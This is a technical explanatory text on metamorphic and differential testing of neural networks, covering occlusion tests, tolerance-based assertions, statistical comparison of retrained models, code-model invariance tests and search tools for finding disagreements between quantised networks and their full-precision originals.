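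Their claim that the same decision cannot produce two labels also calls for caution. The IoU was below 0.8 whenever the label changed, but the method selects pixels that support whichever label the network predicted, so a new label would tend to produce new regions. The method is most safely used to pick out unchanged labels for a person to inspect, starting with cases like the flower, where the new region lies entirely outside the object.

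### Painting out the object or the background

Tian and colleagues tested more directly whether the network relied on the background, by painting over parts of photographs. They used only photographs that already had the object's location marked and that the network classified correctly. They then checked two relations.

- Cover the object and leave the background. The label should change, or the network should become less certain of it. Certainty here means the gap between the two highest probabilities.
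- Keep the object and cover the background. The label should stay the same.

Only the check that covers the background tests prediction invariance. Covering the object removes the basis for the right answer, so the tester expects the output to change. For each relation, the researchers made three copies of each picture, one each with black, grey and white paint, and counted a failure if at least two copies broke the relation.

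The 18 networks were tested on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. When the object in a correctly labelled photograph was covered, they kept the label with no loss of confidence in 0.63% to 2.00% of cases. One network still labelled a photograph "goldfinch" after the bird had been painted over. The networks failed the other relation far more often, changing 8.79% to 18.83% of their correct labels when only the background was covered. Three further networks, which list every object in a scene, had higher failure rates, at 4.71% to 5.49% with the objects covered and 24.38% to 34.91% with the background covered.

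Accuracy did not predict both results in the same way:

| Network | Accuracy | Fails with object covered | Fails with background covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNetLarge | 82.7% | 2.00% | 8.79% |
| MobileNet | 70.3% | 0.63% | 18.83% |

NASNetLarge was the most accurate of the 18 networks and MobileNet the least, and each had the highest rate on one relation and the lowest on the other. This is possibly because NASNetLarge had learned more about both objects and their usual surroundings, so it could make a prediction from either one.

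Many of the failures with the object covered were false alarms. Two students checked a sample of pictures from three of the networks and confirmed that the object was gone in only 64.1%. In most of the others, the photograph contained several of the same thing, such as a tray of sweets, and the dataset had marked just one. The students confirmed 96.4% of the pictures with covered backgrounds. These figures show only that the paint was in the right place, not why the network changed its answer.

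The larger set of failures has another possible explanation. A small ball on a plain grey field is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may have failed because the picture was strange, even if it had relied on the ball in the original. Failures were indeed more common when the object was small. The choice of colours also affected the results. When Tian and colleagues repeated the test on one network, VGG16, with 15 colours instead of three, failures with a covered background rose from 5,394 to 6,612. They concluded that three colours were enough because the two sets of results were strongly correlated, but a 23% increase is large for a tester who wants to report a failure rate.

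When comparing networks, they also recommend leaving out the pictures that fail. Doing so for covered backgrounds raised accuracy by an average of 8.84 points. However, each network failed on different pictures, so each would be scored on a different set, without the pictures that were hardest for it.

Of the two methods, painting is easier to apply because it needs only the network's outputs and a marked object. DeepLIFT needs access to the network's internals but no marking. With both methods, someone still has to look at the pictures when the label is unchanged.

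### Outputs that are not labels

For a network that returns a number, exact equality is too strict. If a driving network steers 4.0 degrees to the left on a clear road and 4.1 degrees on the same road with a little haze, nobody would call that a fault. The assertion becomes

|m(T(x)) − m(x)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the *tolerance*, the largest change that the tester will accept. DeepTest, a tool from 2018 for testing networks that steer cars, used a tolerance for steering angles in this way.

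Choosing the tolerance ε requires judgement about the task. A change of one degree may be harmless in a car park and dangerous on a motorway. A tolerance far below the network's usual error on ordinary inputs will flag differences no larger than that error, so it helps to know the usual error first. If the tester applies several transformations in a row, they should compare each prediction with the one for the source input. With a tolerance of 1 degree, four successive changes of 0.9 degrees in the same direction would each pass when compared with the previous step, although the final angle is 3.6 degrees from the original.

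Some transformations should change a numerical output in a known way. Mirroring a road scene turns a left-hand bend into a right-hand one, so the steering angle should keep its size and reverse its sign: |m(T(x)) + m(x)| ≤ ε. (This works only if nothing else in the scene, such as the side of the road that cars drive on, affects the angle.)

Object detectors return a class and a rectangular box for every object they find. In *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models*, by Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues, the relation holds only if the detector still finds the object, gives it the same class, and puts a box of similar shape in a similar place.

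The tester has to define "similar" with a number, and the obvious choice is IoU, now applied to boxes. Suppose the tester requires an IoU of at least 0.5. If a 100-by-100-pixel box moves 10 pixels to the right, the overlap is 9,000 pixels and the two positions together cover 11,000, so the IoU is 0.82 and the assertion passes. If a 20-by-20-pixel box moves the same distance, the IoU is 200/600, or 0.33, and the assertion fails. A single threshold is therefore much stricter for distant pedestrians, whose boxes are smaller, than for near ones. When the transformation moves objects, the tester also has to move the source's boxes by the same amount before comparing them.

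The transformation in this study was pasting another object into the scene. In one example, a mobile phone is added near a man, and the detector should still detect the man as before. The tool started with the pasted object far away and moved it closer, up to the edge of the area that most influenced the detection. It made 100 images at each of five distances and calculated a *failure rate* for each tested object, the number of failures divided by the number of tests. This is the violation rate for a single source. An overall rate can hide differences between distances. For example, 40 failures in 500 tests would be an overall rate of 8%, but if all 40 occurred at the closest distance, the rate there would be 40%.

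Wang and colleagues tested only objects that the detector had already found reliably, with a score above 0.7. The score is the probability of the correct class multiplied by the overlap with the true box. This threshold gives every test a clear baseline, but calculating the score requires human annotations, and the threshold excludes the faint or partly hidden objects that a detector is most likely to lose.

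### When training itself varies

A trained network normally gives the same output each time it receives the same input. Training, however, starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different networks. This makes it harder to find bugs in the training program. If a tester trains one network on the original pictures and another on blurred copies, and the two disagree about a test image, the cause could equally be a bug or the random starting weights.

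Dwarakanath and colleagues dealt with this in 2018 by fixing the random seeds, the numbers that determine the random start. They had to run their experiments on ordinary processors because graphics processors introduced variation even with fixed seeds. In *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* (January 2025), ur Rehman and Izurieta proposed keeping the randomness and comparing many runs statistically. Their two networks detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. For each of seven transformations, they trained a network 30 times on the original data and 30 times on transformed data, then compared the two groups' predictions for the same test image.

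They compared the groups in several ways. The simplest takes the majority label from each group of 30 and checks that they match. A finer comparison uses the full counts. In their illustration, the networks trained on original data answered "normal" 5 times and "pneumonia" 25 times, and the others answered 7 and 23. If training on transformed data made no difference, the best estimate for each group would be 6 and 24. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared gaps, each divided by its expected count:

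1/6 + 1/24 + 1/6 + 1/24 ≈ 0.42.

A gap at least this large would occur by chance about half the time, so the relation holds. For small counts they used Fisher's exact test instead. They also compared the average probabilities in the two groups, which can detect a shift too small to change any label.

To measure how well this worked, they planted seven faults in each program, such as deleting a line that the training step needs. With all seven transformations combined, every method of comparison found six of the seven faults in each program. Results for individual transformations varied much more. For example, sharpening the X-rays found no faults in one program when they compared majority labels, but four when they compared probabilities.

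The fault that escaped made every trained network give the same output for every image, so the results for original and transformed data matched perfectly, as they would for the sine program that always returns 0. A quick check of whether the outputs vary would have exposed it.

Ur Rehman and Izurieta used the usual 5% significance level and a test set of 624 images. If a tester ran a separate test on each image at that level, even a perfect program would produce about 31 "significant" differences by chance. The tester therefore needs a stricter level for each image or a limit on how many images may differ.

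Retraining also changes which transformations are valid tests. One of the seven turned every X-ray upside down, which would be a doubtful test of a finished network that had only seen upright images. But the network was retrained on upside-down images, so the task stayed the same apart from the orientation. Similarly, a tester could rotate a whole set of handwritten digits by 180 degrees and retrain, because the rotated 6s and 9s would keep their original labels in both training and testing.

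### Invariance tests for text and code

The basic assertion also works for text without changes. CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language systems, calls it an *invariance test*, which changes something that should not matter and requires the same prediction. If a network rates "The flight to Leeds was dreadful" as negative, it should still rate the sentence as negative when "Lyon" replaces "Leeds". The loop, the comparison and the way the violation rate is calculated are the same as for photographs.

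Tests of code models follow the same pattern. Asgari and colleagues counted 121 transformations in the 45 studies they reviewed. Of these studies, 86.5% rename variables or functions, about 64.5% insert code that never runs, such as code inside a block that begins "if (false)", and 58% rearrange the control flow. Only 6% replace calls to one library with equivalent calls to another, although programmers often do that in real projects. Asgari and colleagues attribute the preference to convenience, since renaming is easy to automate and unlikely to change what a program does.

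Renaming can remove useful information from code, because programmers choose names to convey meaning. A human reader would also slow down without them. The review separates 15 kinds of renaming, from replacing a name with a similar word to replacing "test_counter" with a string such as "Bq41wD71". If a model stops recognising a bug once the variable names are gone, it was relying on the names more than on what the code does, much as an image network may rely on the background. A name borrowed from an unrelated program is an even harder test, because it is misleading. Violation rates for renaming can be compared only between studies that renamed things in the same way.

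The most common tasks were deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing and predicting a function's name, each in 29% of the studies. The first task has only two possible answers, so a model that can no longer analyze the program correctly after the transformation will still often give the same answer by chance.

The review came out in 2025, but its search ended in September 2024. The studies tested CodeBERT most often, in 15 of the 45. Only one tested GitHub Copilot, which programmers already used widely. The figures are a good guide to how researchers have built these tests, but they are of very little use for predicting how today's coding models would do on them.

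Newer models mostly write code, where equality of outputs is again unsuitable because two correct programs can differ in every line. About a quarter of the reviewed studies use BLEU, which scores how many words and short phrases an output shares with a reference answer, but a program can share nearly all its words with a correct one and still fail because of a single wrong sign. A better relation is that the programs generated from the source and follow-up inputs should pass the same tests. This requires a set of tests for every task, and writing them brings back some of the manual work that follow-up assertions were meant to avoid.

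## Comparing the quantised network with its full-precision original

DiverGet's assertion joins two conditions:

(m_o(T(x)) = m_q(T(x))) ∧ (m_o(x) = y).

If the original network mislabels x, the second condition makes the assertion fail for every follow-up input made from x, whatever the quantised network predicts. Such failures are few on an easy task but dominate the result on a hard one. *RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of quantised image classifiers, reports that the full-precision ResNet18 labels 71.06% of ImageNet photographs correctly. If a tester made ten follow-up inputs from each of 1,000 of these photographs and asserted the whole formula, about 2,900 of the 10,000 assertions would fail even if the quantised network made no mistakes.

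The second condition makes sense as a *precondition*, which decides whether a test should run at all. Written that way, the assertion is an implication:

(m_o(x) = y) ⇒ (m_o(T(x)) = m_q(T(x))).

When Haj Yahmed and colleagues compared different versions of DiverGet, they drew source inputs only from those that the original network labels correctly. The algorithm then stores a valid follow-up input whenever m_o(T(x)) ≠ m_q(T(x)), without using y again. Their networks had published accuracies of at least 99.79%, so the formula and the algorithm would rarely have given different results for them.

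### Disagreements that were there before

The precondition does not constrain m_q(x), so the pair check can fail even when neither network breaks prediction invariance. Suppose the original network labels a photograph "ambulance" both before and after brightening, and the quantised network labels it "van" both times. The source satisfies the precondition and the pair check fails, so the tester records a disagreement under brightening. The tester would have found the same disagreement by comparing the two networks on the source.

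The missing check is whether the original and quantised networks agree on the source input, m_o(x) = m_q(x). If m_o(x) = y also holds, both networks label the source correctly. If they then disagree on a valid follow-up input, at least one of them has changed from a correct prediction to an incorrect one.

Haj Yahmed and colleagues tested DiverGet on eight combinations of network, dataset and quantisation method. In one combination, the original and quantised networks disagreed on 136 untransformed test inputs. In two others they disagreed on 40 and 10, and in the remaining five on one or none. Randomly chosen distortions produced 1,609 difference-inducing inputs in the first combination. The published counts don't separate out those that came from sources on which the networks already disagreed, but such a source can yield a disagreement under almost every mild distortion. A few of these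 sources could noticeably raise the divergence rate, and each one inflates the success rate because the networks disagreed on it before any distortion was applied.

*Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents DFLARE, which starts every search from an input on which the two networks agree. Unlike DiverGet, DFLARE does not require a correct label, so the networks may agree on a wrong one. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) compared a 32-bit digit classifier with a 16-bit copy that gave the same label on all 10,000 test images, so the networks agreed on every source input without any filtering.

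A comparison with both conditions looks like this:

```
for x, y in test_set:
    if m_o(x) != y:
        original_wrong += 1
    elif m_q(x) != y:
        already_different += 1
    else:
        for T in transformations:
            follow_up = T(x, random_setting(T))
            if valid(x, follow_up):
                check(m_o(follow_up) == m_q(follow_up))
```

The counter `already_different` belongs in the results because it counts the source inputs whose predictions were changed by quantisation alone. For the three 8-bit pairs that Tian and colleagues took from earlier work, the networks disagreed on only 9, 5 and 62 of 10,000 test images. But in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that DenseNet-121 and its 8-bit copy disagreed on 2,830 of 8,154 wildlife photographs, and that the conversion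 had lowered accuracy by 19 points. A tester who dropped those photographs without reporting it would be testing the copy only on images where it still agreed with the original.

The code also draws the random setting once and gives both networks the same follow-up input. This is easy to get wrong when the original runs on a server and the copy on a phone. Xiao and colleagues point out that different image libraries decode the same file into slightly different pixel values, and that different resizing methods also produce slightly different values. If each device prepares its own pictures, some disagreements will come from the image library. It is safer to prepare the pixels once, save them, and load the saved array on both devices.

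### Why a harmless change exposes the rounding

A quantised network that agrees with the original on nearly all ordinary inputs can disagree with it more often on transformed inputs, even when the transformation preserves the right answer. This is due to the networks' prediction margins.

Let s_a be the original network's score for its first choice and s_b its score for some other class. Quantisation changes these scores by e_a and e_b, so in the quantised network the gap between them is

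(s_a − s_b) + (e_a − e_b).

Quantisation changes the label only if it narrows the gap between the original network's top class and some other class by more than the gap's original width. Suppose it narrows the gap between the first and second choices by 0.1. If the original's margin on a source input is 2.0, the quantised network's margin is 1.9, and comparing their labels shows no difference. If a transformation cuts the original's margin to 0.05, the original still gives the right label, but the same shift of 0.1 turns the gap into −0.05 and the quantised network picks the second choice.

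If quantisation moves no score by more than ε, the margin between the top two scores can shrink by at most 2ε, so the label cannot change on any input whose margin exceeds 2ε. Disagreements can occur only on inputs with smaller margins, and a transformation that makes the picture harder to classify produces more of these. For example, 40 of 10,000 source inputs might have margins below 0.1, rising to 400 after blurring. If quantisation changes each margin by 0.1, reducing it half of the time, it changes about 20 labels on the source inputs and 200 on the blurred copies.

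The size of the shift can change, though. In the ambulance example with four weights, rounding lowered the ambulance score by 0.1 on the source photograph and by 0.3 on the brightened one, because brightening had doubled the feature whose weight changed most in rounding. Limits on activations might have a similar effect. Xiao and colleagues describe DoReFa, a quantisation method that clips every activation to the range from 0 to 1. A transformation that pushed more activations past such a limit would make the quantised copy lose more information.

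Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence for the margin explanation. They compared eight networks with 8-bit and 16-bit copies made by Google's TensorFlow Lite and Apple's CoreML. They ran each pair on ordinary test data and on data that had shifted, such as by blur, fog or noise. In 241 of 294 comparisons, the shifted data produced more disagreements than the ordinary data. One 8-bit copy of LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, disagreed with its original on 14 of 10,000 ordinary digits and on 542 digits with simulated fog.

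They then looked at the inputs that caused disagreements. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the top label had a probability of at least 0.8 on 462 of 500 ordinary inputs but on only 110 of 536 disagreements. They trained a simple classifier on equal numbers of disagreements and ordinary inputs to see how well the margin alone could separate them. Their margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, not the two highest scores. They measured the classifier by the chance that it ranks a random disagreement above a random ordinary input, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the image networks, the result was between 0.63 and 0.97, and mostly above 0.9. The margin nearly always did better than the three other measures of uncertainty they tried.

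The weakest results all came from versions of DenseNet-121. That fits the explanation, since the standard version of this network had lost so much accuracy in conversion. Large shifts can change the label even when the margin is wide.

Two of their findings fit less well. Some disagreements had probability margins above 0.95, including 226 on CIFAR-10, and all of these came from 8-bit TensorFlow Lite copies. A gap of 0.95 between the two highest probabilities means the first is at least 39 times the second (0.975 against 0.025), so the scores differ by at least ln 39, or about 3.7, which is too much for a small rounding error to reverse. Hu and colleagues suggest that the conversion had moved the boundary between classes a long way in some areas. A tester who finds such a case should suspect the conversion before the picture.

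Quantised networks sometimes disagreed with their originals less often on transformed inputs than on the source inputs. For the 8-bit TensorFlow Lite copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks, this happened in 33 of 38 comparisons. One copy disagreed with its original on 514 ordinary test images but on only 70 brightened ones. Margins don't obviously explain this, since brightening should not make pictures easier than the ones the network was trained on. The result is a good reason to run the comparison on the source inputs too, rather than assume that transformed inputs are always the harder test.

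### One set of results, three tests

Take 1,000 valid follow-up inputs from sources that both networks label correctly. The numbers are invented:

| Original on T(x) | Quantised on T(x) | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 900 |
| right | wrong | 30 |
| wrong | right | 10 |
| wrong | wrong, same label | 50 |
| wrong | wrong, different label | 10 |

Both networks labelled the source inputs correctly, so a wrong label on a follow-up input also violates prediction invariance. The original has 10 + 50 + 10 = 70 violations and the quantised network has 30 + 50 + 10 = 90. The two networks disagree on 30 + 10 + 10 = 50 inputs. Quantisation introduced 30 new errors, which are inputs that only the quantised network mislabels.

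A tester can therefore report 50, 70 and 90, or 30, depending on which test they write:

| Design | What counts as a failure | Failures | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct equality | m_o(T(x)) ≠ m_q(T(x)) | 50 | Does the copy give the same answers as the original? |
| Separate violation rates | m(T(x)) ≠ m(x), for each network | 70 and 90 | How robust is each network? |
| New errors only | m_o(T(x)) = y and m_q(T(x)) ≠ y | 30 | Which correct answers did quantisation lose? |

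**Direct equality** suits a developer who wants to swap one network for the other without affecting other software. If that software depends on the original's answers, any change may cause trouble, even one of the ten where the quantised network is right and the original wrong. But the figure of 50 is a poor measure of harm, because in 20 of these cases the original was wrong too, so quantisation changed a mistake.

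The equality check also passes the 50 inputs on which both networks make the same mistake. These *shared errors* are most of the original's 70 violations, and a tester who looked only at disagreements would miss them.

Separate violation rates count the errors that both networks make, which a direct comparison of their predictions misses. The original fails on 70 of 1,000 follow-up inputs (7%) and the quantised network on 90 (9%), and each rate can be interpreted on its own. The rates are also easy to collect, because the two networks can run at different times and on different machines. However, they don't show how many failures overlap. With these same rates, the networks would disagree on 20 inputs if the quantised network made all of the original's mistakes and 20 more, or on 160 if they never failed on the same input.

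The difference between the rates is smaller than the rate of new errors because corrections offset some of them. Subtracting 10 corrections from 30 new errors leaves 20, or two percentage points. Hu and colleagues found a case where corrections offset all the new errors. A 16-bit CoreML copy of DenseNet-121 gave different predictions from the original on 216 photographs from unfamiliar camera locations, but its accuracy on photographs from those locations was unchanged.

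**New errors only** comes closest to the question that most people have in mind when they test a quantised network. As an assertion it is

(m_o(T(x)) = y) ⇒ (m_q(T(x)) = y),

which moves the precondition from the source to the follow-up input and still needs only the source's label. A fair rate would be 30 out of the 930 inputs that the original got right, or 3.2%, since a network can't lose an answer that its original never had.

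This design depends more than the others on the follow-up inputs being valid. If a rotation turns a 6 into a 9, and the original network still predicts "6" while the quantised network predicts "9", the test records a new error even though the quantised network classified the digit correctly. Direct equality would correctly report only that the networks differ. The design also ignores the ten inputs on which both networks are wrong in different ways. That is usually reasonable, but misclassifying an ambulance as a van may matter much less than misclassifying it as an empty road.

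The tester doesn't have to choose between the three results before the test. If the tester saves y, m_o(T(x)) and m_q(T(x)) for every follow-up input, a single run provides all three results and all five rows of the first table. A good default is to report new errors as the harm done by quantisation, with the corrections next to them, and to include the original's violation rate so that readers can also see the shared errors. Checking whether a difference of 30 against 10 could be due to chance takes a separate calculation.

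### Natural distortions or adversarial noise

Haj Yahmed and colleagues looked for disagreements using natural distortions rather than adversarial changes. An *adversarial* change is one that an algorithm has designed to make a network fail, usually by altering many pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. The researchers argue that even the best networks still fail under adversarial attack, so the original would often be wrong as well, and a disagreement would be weak evidence of whether quantisation had preserved the original's robustness. They also consider a disagreement less interesting if the input is ambiguous or would never occur in practice.

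Odena and Goodfellow made an argument similar to the second one in 2018. They added random noise to handwritten digits but changed no pixel by more than 0.4, because nearly all images close to a real digit have a clear class, and they considered disagreements on "garbage" images less interesting. Within this limit, they found disagreements for 70% of the digits they tried. The limit is loose, however. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, a change of 0.4 would be about 100 of the usual 255 grey levels, which is plainly visible.

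The first reason has some support. Before building DFLARE, Tian and colleagues used two standard attacks to make adversarial images for three compressed digit classifiers. On average, only 18.6 of 10,000 images made a compressed network disagree with its original. If the attacks worked as intended, most of the rest were shared errors, with both networks giving the same wrong answer. However, this was a preliminary check on easy images, and the attacks were designed to make one network err, not to make two disagree. DFLARE's later results show that noise can make the two networks disagree when the search aims for disagreement.

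The first reason applies to natural distortions too. Xiao and colleagues tested networks on 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. The full-precision ResNet18 fell from 71.06% accuracy on ordinary photographs to an average of 32.78% on corrupted ones, so the original was often wrong on the follow-up inputs, mislabelling about two-thirds of them. DiverGet's distortions may be milder than these, but its precondition checks the original only on the source, so it would not filter out such cases. Checking the original on T(x), as the test for new errors does, would filter them out for any kind of change.

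The second reason holds for random noise with no recognisable content and for images stretched until nobody can read them. It is much weaker for adversarial noise in the usual sense. The smallest attacks in *RobustMQ* changed each pixel by at most 0.5/255, half of one grey level. A change that small would not make a photograph ambiguous to a person, whereas thick fog or strong blur easily can.

Natural distortions suit this comparison better than the strongest attacks because the pair check needs one follow-up input, T(x), that goes to both networks. A blur or a change of brightness is the same for both, but the strongest attacks are *white-box*, meaning they use the network's own weights to choose which pixels to change. Attacking the original and the quantised copy therefore produces different images from the same source. The tester can still compare how often each network fails, but can't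 check whether the networks agree on T(x), because each has received a different version of it.

Xiao and colleagues compared the networks separately in this way, and found that the two kinds of change can lead to opposite conclusions. These are their accuracy figures for ResNet18 and the copies made with DoReFa. The attack in the last row, called FGSM, works out once for each pixel which direction increases the network's error, then moves the pixel half a grey level that way:

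| Test images | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 71.06% | 71.51% | 70.60% | 62.31% |
| Natural corruptions (average) | 32.78% | 31.70% | 30.88% | 23.30% |
| FGSM attack | 26.36% | 25.79% | 31.50% | 37.66% |

Accuracy on corrupted photographs falls as the number of bits goes down, but the 2-bit copy is the most accurate under attack. A tester who relied on the attack would therefore choose the copy that does worst on everything else.

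Part of the quantised network's advantage under attack may arise because rounding weakens the attack without making the network more stable. White-box attacks depend on *gradients*, which measure how the network's error responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Rounding makes gradients less reliable, and Tian and colleagues note that they aren't even defined for integer weights. Xiao and colleagues' figures are consistent with this explanation. When they counted a photograph as correct only if it survived every small attack they tried, the 2-bit copy's lead over the original shrank from 11.3 points to about 4 (5.55% against 1.30%). Against larger attacks, every network's accuracy fell almost to zero.

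The evidence that quantised networks are weaker under natural corruptions is more convincing, but at 8 bits the effect is small. The 8-bit copy was slightly more accurate than the original on ordinary photographs and about one percentage point less accurate on corrupted ones. On short sequences in which a distortion gradually changes, the original changed its label between neighbouring frames 9.8% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the 8-bit copy and 28.3% for the 2-bit copy. All the copies came from quantisation-aware training, so the extra training may account for some of these differences. The results date from 2023 and cover four older image classifiers, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its size.

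The same figures help with choosing among natural distortions. Xiao and colleagues single out impulse noise, which scatters black and white pixels, because it did the most damage to the quantised ResNet18 networks, but it also did the most damage to the original. The gap between the two matters more in a comparison, since a distortion that is equally hard for both networks mostly produces shared errors. For the 8-bit DoReFa copy, the gap was widest under defocus blur, where the original scored 28.34% and the copy 25.96%. The gap was 1.9 points under impulse noise and only 0.2 under Gaussian noise, which also cut both networks' accuracy to about a quarter.

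## Searching for transformed inputs that make the two networks disagree

Ordinary test data rarely makes a quantised network disagree with its original. Tian and colleagues, who built the search tool DFLARE, counted disagreements between three networks and their 8-bit copies on both training and test data. Two digit classifiers disagreed with their copies on 83 and 23 of 60,000 training images, and a classifier of small colour photographs did so on 75 of 50,000. On test data, one of the digit classifiers disagreed with its copy on only 5 of 10,000 images. At that rate, a tester would need about 200,000 new images to find a hundred disagreements.

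Part of the reason is that a copy that often disagrees with the original on the test set usually loses accuracy too, so its developers notice and fix it before release. Also, for most ordinary inputs, the gap between the top two scores is too large for rounding to change the prediction.

Randomly transforming the inputs narrows some of these margins. A tester can also search by trying a change, seeing how the networks respond and using the result to choose the next change. Six tools published between 2018 and 2023 work this way. Their developers tested them mostly on image classifiers that are small by today's standards, so the counts they reported are mainly of historical interest. The search methods and the weaknesses in how researchers compared them are more relevant to testers now.

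### Fuzzing for new internal states

*Fuzzing* looks for bugs in a program by making random changes to its inputs. A *coverage-guided* fuzzer keeps a changed input, and goes on to change it further, if it made the program run code that no earlier input had reached. This doesn't carry over directly to a neural network, which runs nearly the same code for every input. In TensorFuzz (2018), Odena and Goodfellow used the network's activations instead:

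1. Pick an image from the pool, favouring recent additions.
2. Add random noise, but keep every pixel within 0.4 of its value in the source image.
3. Run both networks on the result, and store the image if their labels differ.
4. Find the most similar set of activations seen so far. If even that one is more than a fixed distance away, add the image to the pool.

TensorFuzz compared the 32-bit digit classifier with its 16-bit copy, measuring coverage only on the 32-bit network. The two networks agreed on every image in the test set, but for 70% of the images it started from, TensorFuzz found a nearby input on which they disagreed. Random search found no disagreements with the same number of changes.

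The published plot shows ten runs, so the 70% may mean seven images out of ten, in which case the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The fuzzer adds noise to images that already contain noise, so its changes can build up towards the limit. Odena and Goodfellow don't separate this effect from that of the coverage measure.

Instead of noise alone, *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) used eight transformations: contrast, brightness, blur, noise, shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation. A limit on pixel changes rejects harmless rotations, so DeepHunter allows one geometric change per image and measures later pixel changes against the resulting image. If only a small share of the pixels has changed, those pixels can change by any amount. Otherwise, no pixel can change by more than a set fraction of the full range of pixel values. The method still depends on someone choosing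 a safe range for the geometric change.

Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter for 24 hours on each of seven original networks, once for each of six coverage measures. They then gave the resulting images to copies of the networks in which they had cut 1%, 50% or all of the weights from 32 to 16 bits. One set of images can test any number of copies without repeating the search, but DeepHunter does not search directly for inputs on which the original and the copy disagree.

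With all weights cut to 16 bits, six of the seven networks disagreed with their copies on 0 to 1,113 images, depending on the network and the coverage measure. The seventh, ResNet-50, disagreed with its copy on 11,793 to 58,747 images. It disagreed on only 6 to 22 when 1% of its weights were cut, and on almost as many with half of them cut as with all. Rounding errors would normally build up more gradually, so a fault in the conversion seems a likelier explanation. Xie and colleagues report counts, not rates, which makes it hard to compare networks.

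### One loop for both assertions

TensorFuzz and DeepHunter both search by changing images. In DeepEvolution (2019), Ben Braiek and Khomh search for good *settings* instead. A list of numbers, or vector, holds the brightness factor, the rotation angle and so on, and the tool looks for vectors that produce useful test images. Its loop runs as follows:

1. Draw ten random vectors from ranges tuned by hand.
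2. Apply each vector to the source images.
3. Reject any image whose structural similarity to its source is too low.
4. Run the follow-up tests. Store the image if a network mislabels it, or if the original and the quantised network give it different labels.
5. Score each vector by how many new neurons its images activate.
6. Use the scores to produce ten new vectors, and repeat for ten rounds.

The loop can serve both assertions because they need the same images and differ only in which labels step 4 compares. The score in step 5 is the *fitness function*, the quantity that the search tries to increase:

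fitness = 0.1 × (neurons that the source did not activate) + 1.0 × (neurons that no earlier image activated).

For step 6, Ben Braiek and Khomh tried seven *swarm algorithms*, which move a group of candidates through the space of possible settings. Most take their names from animals. These are some of the results for 50 handwritten digits:

| Search method | Neurons activated | Wrong labels | Disagreements after quantisation |
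|---|---|---|---|
| Cuckoo search | 94.74% | 1,567 | 71 |
| Whale optimisation | 94.55% | 1,702 | 24 |
| Bat algorithm | 94.85% | 488 | 32 |
| Particle swarm | 91.11% | 1,116 | 42 |
| TensorFuzz | not given | not given | 8 |

With cuckoo search, wrong labels outnumber disagreements by 22 to 1, which is only a rough indication that a 16-bit copy behaves very much like its original. If both counts came from the same images, the copy would share nearly all the original's mistakes. But Ben Braiek and Khomh present the counts as answers to separate questions, each averaged over at least three runs, and don't say whether the runs were the same.

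Whale optimisation found the most wrong labels of all seven algorithms and the fewest disagreements. With so few runs this could be partly chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a search good at making one network mislabel inputs will also be good at making two networks disagree.

The comparison with TensorFuzz is fairer in one respect, because each tool produced the same number of images from each source. The seven algorithms each found between 24 and 71 disagreements, while TensorFuzz found 8. However, TensorFuzz could only add noise, whereas DeepEvolution could also blur, brighten and rotate images. The experiment did not include random draws from DeepEvolution's transformations, which would have shown how much the search contributed.

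### Searching by the networks' outputs

DiffChaser, also from 2019, guides its search by the networks' probabilities instead of their neurons. As Tian and colleagues describe it, the tool makes a pool of altered copies of one source image, combines pairs of them, and keeps those on which either network is least certain. It measures certainty by the gap between the highest probability and one of the lower ones. This fits the explanation that small margins cause disagreements. But the tool measures the gap separately for each network, so an image can score well when both networks are equally uncertain and still agree. DiffChaser also has to run both networks on a large part of the pool in every round.

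Tian and colleagues first described DFLARE in 2021 and published it in a journal in 2023. It works on one image at a time:

1. Apply one of six changes to the best image so far, beginning with the source. The changes are random pixel values, two kinds of noise and three kinds of blur.
2. Run both networks, and stop if their labels differ.
3. Otherwise, keep the new image if its fitness is at least as high as that of the best so far.
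4. Choose the next change, favouring kinds that have often raised the fitness, and repeat.

Write p_o for the probability that the original gives to its first choice and p_q for the quantised network's. The fitness is

|p_o − p_q| / 0.001 + N,

where N is 1 if the two networks' probabilities are unlike any pair seen earlier in the search, and 0 otherwise. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.88, the first part is 20 and N can add only 1. The novelty term therefore matters only when two images produce almost the same difference.

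Even so, removing N lowered the average success rate over 21 pairs of networks from 100% to 83%, and to about 40% for two 8-bit digit classifiers. A possible reason is that both networks are almost certain of a clear digit, so p_o − p_q is close to zero for every small change and can't guide the search. N keeps the search going in such cases by rewarding new outputs.

Step 4 contributed much less. DFLARE ranks the six changes by how often each has raised the fitness. It always accepts a switch to a higher-ranked change, and accepts a switch from the best to the worst with probability (5/6)⁵, or about 40%. When Tian and colleagues chose the changes at random instead, the search needed only about 5% more runs of the networks.

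DFLARE and DiffChaser each searched from 500 source images for every pair of original network and copy, with a limit of 180 seconds per image. The copies were quantised networks, pruned networks, which have had some weights removed, and smaller networks trained to imitate the original. DFLARE found a disagreement from every image. DiffChaser found one from an average of 96% of images on digits and small photographs, but from only 12% to 21% on three large networks trained on ImageNet. On average, DFLARE ran the two networks 25 times per disagreement, compared with 3,643 times for DiffChaser. Both tools used the same six changes to the images, so the gap is good evidence that DFLARE's search is more efficient.

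The 100% success rate is weaker evidence about the quantised networks because DFLARE does not check whether a changed image still shows the same thing. It only keeps pixel values within the legal range. Tian and colleagues rely on the changes resembling natural defects, such as dirt on a lens. Each change may do so, but several mild changes together can make an image unrecognisable to a person. A tester using DFLARE for follow-up assertions would have to add a validity check, which would probably lower the success rate.

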